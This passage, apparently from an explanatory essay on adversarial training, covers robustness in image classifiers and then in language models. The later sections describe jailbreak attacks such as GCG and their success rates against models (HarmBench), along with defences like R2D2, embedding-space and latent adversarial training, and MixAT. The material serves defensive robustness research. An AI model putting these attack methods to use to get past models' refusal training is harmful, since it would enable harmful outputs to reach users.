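| Large | + LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | + DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Some of these rows differ in only one respect. Adding new images to the Large network's data, without training for longer, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and tripling the length of the first stage added another 2.2. On ImageNet alone, switching from the Large network to the Huge one barely helped, so the bigger network seems to need more data.

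The biggest increases are harder to attribute to any one change. Between the last two rows, the network, the data, the length of training, the image size and the number of attack steps all change. A single run like this can show that a certain robustness is attainable and that SGD-style training against an approximate attack still works with a billion parameters, but not which changes mattered or how much the result would vary across repeats.

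### Would a better inner search help?

Wang, Li and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the attack itself, using the Base network on ImageNet. They changed the number of PGD steps in one stage at a time and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Stage in which the steps vary | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, followed by a second stage with three steps | 52.5% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
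| Second stage, after a first stage with one step | 50.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

In the long first stage, extra steps made no difference. In the short second stage, adding a second step gained 1.7 points, and adding a third gained only 0.2 more. The results all fall within 2 points of each other, while scaling up the data and the network gained almost 16 points on the same measure. This agrees with the earlier finding that training can start with weak attacks as long as they become stronger later.

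Four other ImageNet networks, listed by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show the same pattern. All four were trained with three-step PGD at the same ε, but their accuracies under AutoAttack range from 42.2% for a ResNet with 45 million parameters to 62.3% for a Swin transformer with 197 million. Since the number of inner steps was the same, the 20-point difference came from the architecture and the rest of the training recipe.

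The quality of the inner search doesn't currently seem to be the main limit on robustness for images, but the evidence is incomplete. The AdvXL experiment tested at most three steps and used a small ε, where the loss is closer to linear and a weak attack is more accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues always used ten steps. A direct test would be to retrain one of the large CIFAR-10 networks on the same data with 40 steps or several restarts, and see whether AutoAttack still succeeds as often.

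### The standing in 2026

The leaderboard has changed little since these runs. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same network after training and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. But its accuracy is only 73.10%, lower than without the operation, under an attack that backpropagates through a smooth approximation of that operation. The higher AutoAttack score looks like another case of gradient masking.

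The highest listed figure on ImageNet is 62.12%. It is also for a network with MeanSparse, and it may be too high for the same reason. AdvXL's 71.0% isn't on the list.

Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. Where figures existed, Bunzel compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and found an average accuracy gap of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

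Robust networks also don't classify images quite as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks used agreed with people about half the time, partly because a person's choice could match only one network of the pair. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to generate the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These results show that a good solution to the min-max problem leaves other differences from human vision in place. They don't show that training failed to solve the problem, because the images don't lie within a small box around any photograph.

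### Why text is harder to attack by gradient

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes everything else from the embeddings. Backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along that gradient almost never ends at the embedding of another token. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

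Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the current token has e = 0, and the only alternatives have e = −1 and e = 3. Let the loss be 2 + e − e²/2. At the current token, the loss is 2 and its slope is 1, so an attack on the embedding increases e and reaches a loss of 2.5 at e = 1. No token has that embedding. Both real alternatives have a loss of 0.5, so the attacker does best by keeping the current token.

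In this example, the attack on embeddings overestimates the worst-case loss over real texts. It can also underestimate that loss, because a token with a much higher loss may lie outside the range the attack searches. The attack's result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The discreteness of text affects only the search for adversarial examples. A finite set of texts is closed and bounded, so Danskin's theorem still applies to the maximum over it. Once an attack has found a text, the training step can hold it fixed and backpropagate to the parameters, as with images.

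### Searching over token sequences

The usual goal for language models is to refuse harmful requests however the attacker phrases them. *HarmBench* (2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 language models by success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to carry out or attempt. None of the attacks worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Within each of six model families, success rates hardly depended on size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models weren't trained against a search for successful attacks, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from scale on images. According to the paper, which cites the GPT-4 and Llama 2 reports, developers at the time built defences into their models mostly through ordinary fine-tuning and preference training on safety data.

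It also introduces a form of adversarial training called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). The inner maximisation is GCG, a search over token sequences guided partly by gradients. It looks for a text x that maximises the probability p of a given harmful reply. A single search takes about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat at every update. R2D2 borrows the solution from Free, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, and keeps its attacks from one update to the next:

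1. Keep a pool of 180 attack texts, each with its own harmful target reply.
2. For each update, draw eight of them and improve each by five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model to lower −log(1 − p) and to raise the probability q of a fixed refusal. Add an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations to preserve usefulness.
4. Every 50 updates, start a fifth of the pool afresh.

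The term −log(1 − p) rises with p, so the attacker and the model have exactly opposed aims on this term, as in the min-max objective. But the attacker doesn't try to lower q in the refusal term, −log q, so Danskin's theorem doesn't justify ignoring the attack's effect on that term. A similar problem arises with BETA's separate objectives.

The run made 500 updates in 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 card-hours. A full search for each of its 4,000 attacked texts would have taken about 1,300 card-hours. On average, though, more than 20 updates pass before a text is used again, and the model changes in the meantime.

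GCG had a success rate of 5.9% against the model trained with R2D2, which is based on Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. Averaged over three versions of GCG, the success rate against the R2D2 model was about a quarter of the rate against Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model. The Llama models were trained differently at every stage, so the fairer comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which was trained from the same base model with the same code but without R2D2. Every attack had a lower success rate against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr.

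The improvement was smaller for attacks that search differently from GCG, including several that use no gradients. The paper concludes that training may need a mixture of attacks. Gradient masking could also be part of the reason for the smaller improvement, since one of its warning signs is that gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, so R2D2 may not have caused the whole drop.

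### Perturbing the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) avoids the token search by letting the attacker change the embeddings directly. The inner maximisation is then continuous, as it is for images, so the attacker can follow the gradient.

It is less clear whether the resulting robustness carries over to real texts. Raina and colleagues note that researchers have blamed the limited success of earlier embedding methods on perturbations that don't resemble real attacks on text. Some methods therefore restrict the attacker to mixtures of a word's synonym embeddings. Raina and colleagues compared both kinds of embedding method with training on real altered texts, using the film-review classifier. The last four columns give accuracy under attacks that change words or characters.

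| Training method | Unaltered | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 33.7% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| Mixtures of synonyms | 87.8% | 33.6% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Texts altered by DeepWordBug | 87.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% |

Changing the embeddings gained 2 to 6 points under every attack. Restricting the changes to synonyms didn't help overall. Training on DeepWordBug's altered texts gained 17 points under that attack, but only 3 to 6 under the others. All these gains are far smaller than those on images, where adversarial training raises robust accuracy from almost zero to over 40%. The text models are small classifiers, though, and a model that only has to refuse may have an easier task.

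### Perturbing the hidden layers

The attacker can also act deeper inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a language model into a first part f, which turns the text into hidden activations, and a second part g, which turns those into a reply. With additive changes, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

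The method uses PGD to find δ and adds it to the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. In the targeted version, the training data pair each request with a harmless and a harmful reply. The attacker pushes the activations towards the harmful reply, and the outer step trains the model to give the harmless one anyway. The method also trains on a separate set of harmless data to preserve the model's usefulness.

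Perturbing the activations makes the inner maximisation continuous, but a perturbation may not correspond to any text a user could type. Training may therefore teach the model to resist attacks that can't happen, though it might also teach it to resist failures that no text search has found. The size limit is less meaningful than for pixels because the model computes its own activations. Training could in principle make the activations larger, so that a change of length ε matters less, without making the model any harder to attack through text.

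### Mixing discrete and continuous attacks

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of inner maximisation. It reports that language models trained only on continuous perturbations, or only on a limited set of discrete attacks, generalise less well to other attacks, and that the mixture produced significantly more robust models than earlier methods. R2D2's uneven results across attacks and the last row of Raina and colleagues' table fit this finding. Both suggest that covering the range of possible attacks is a bigger problem for text than for images. On CIFAR-10, training against PGD also protects against most of what AutoAttack tries, whereas a language model trained against one kind of search can remain much more vulnerable to another.
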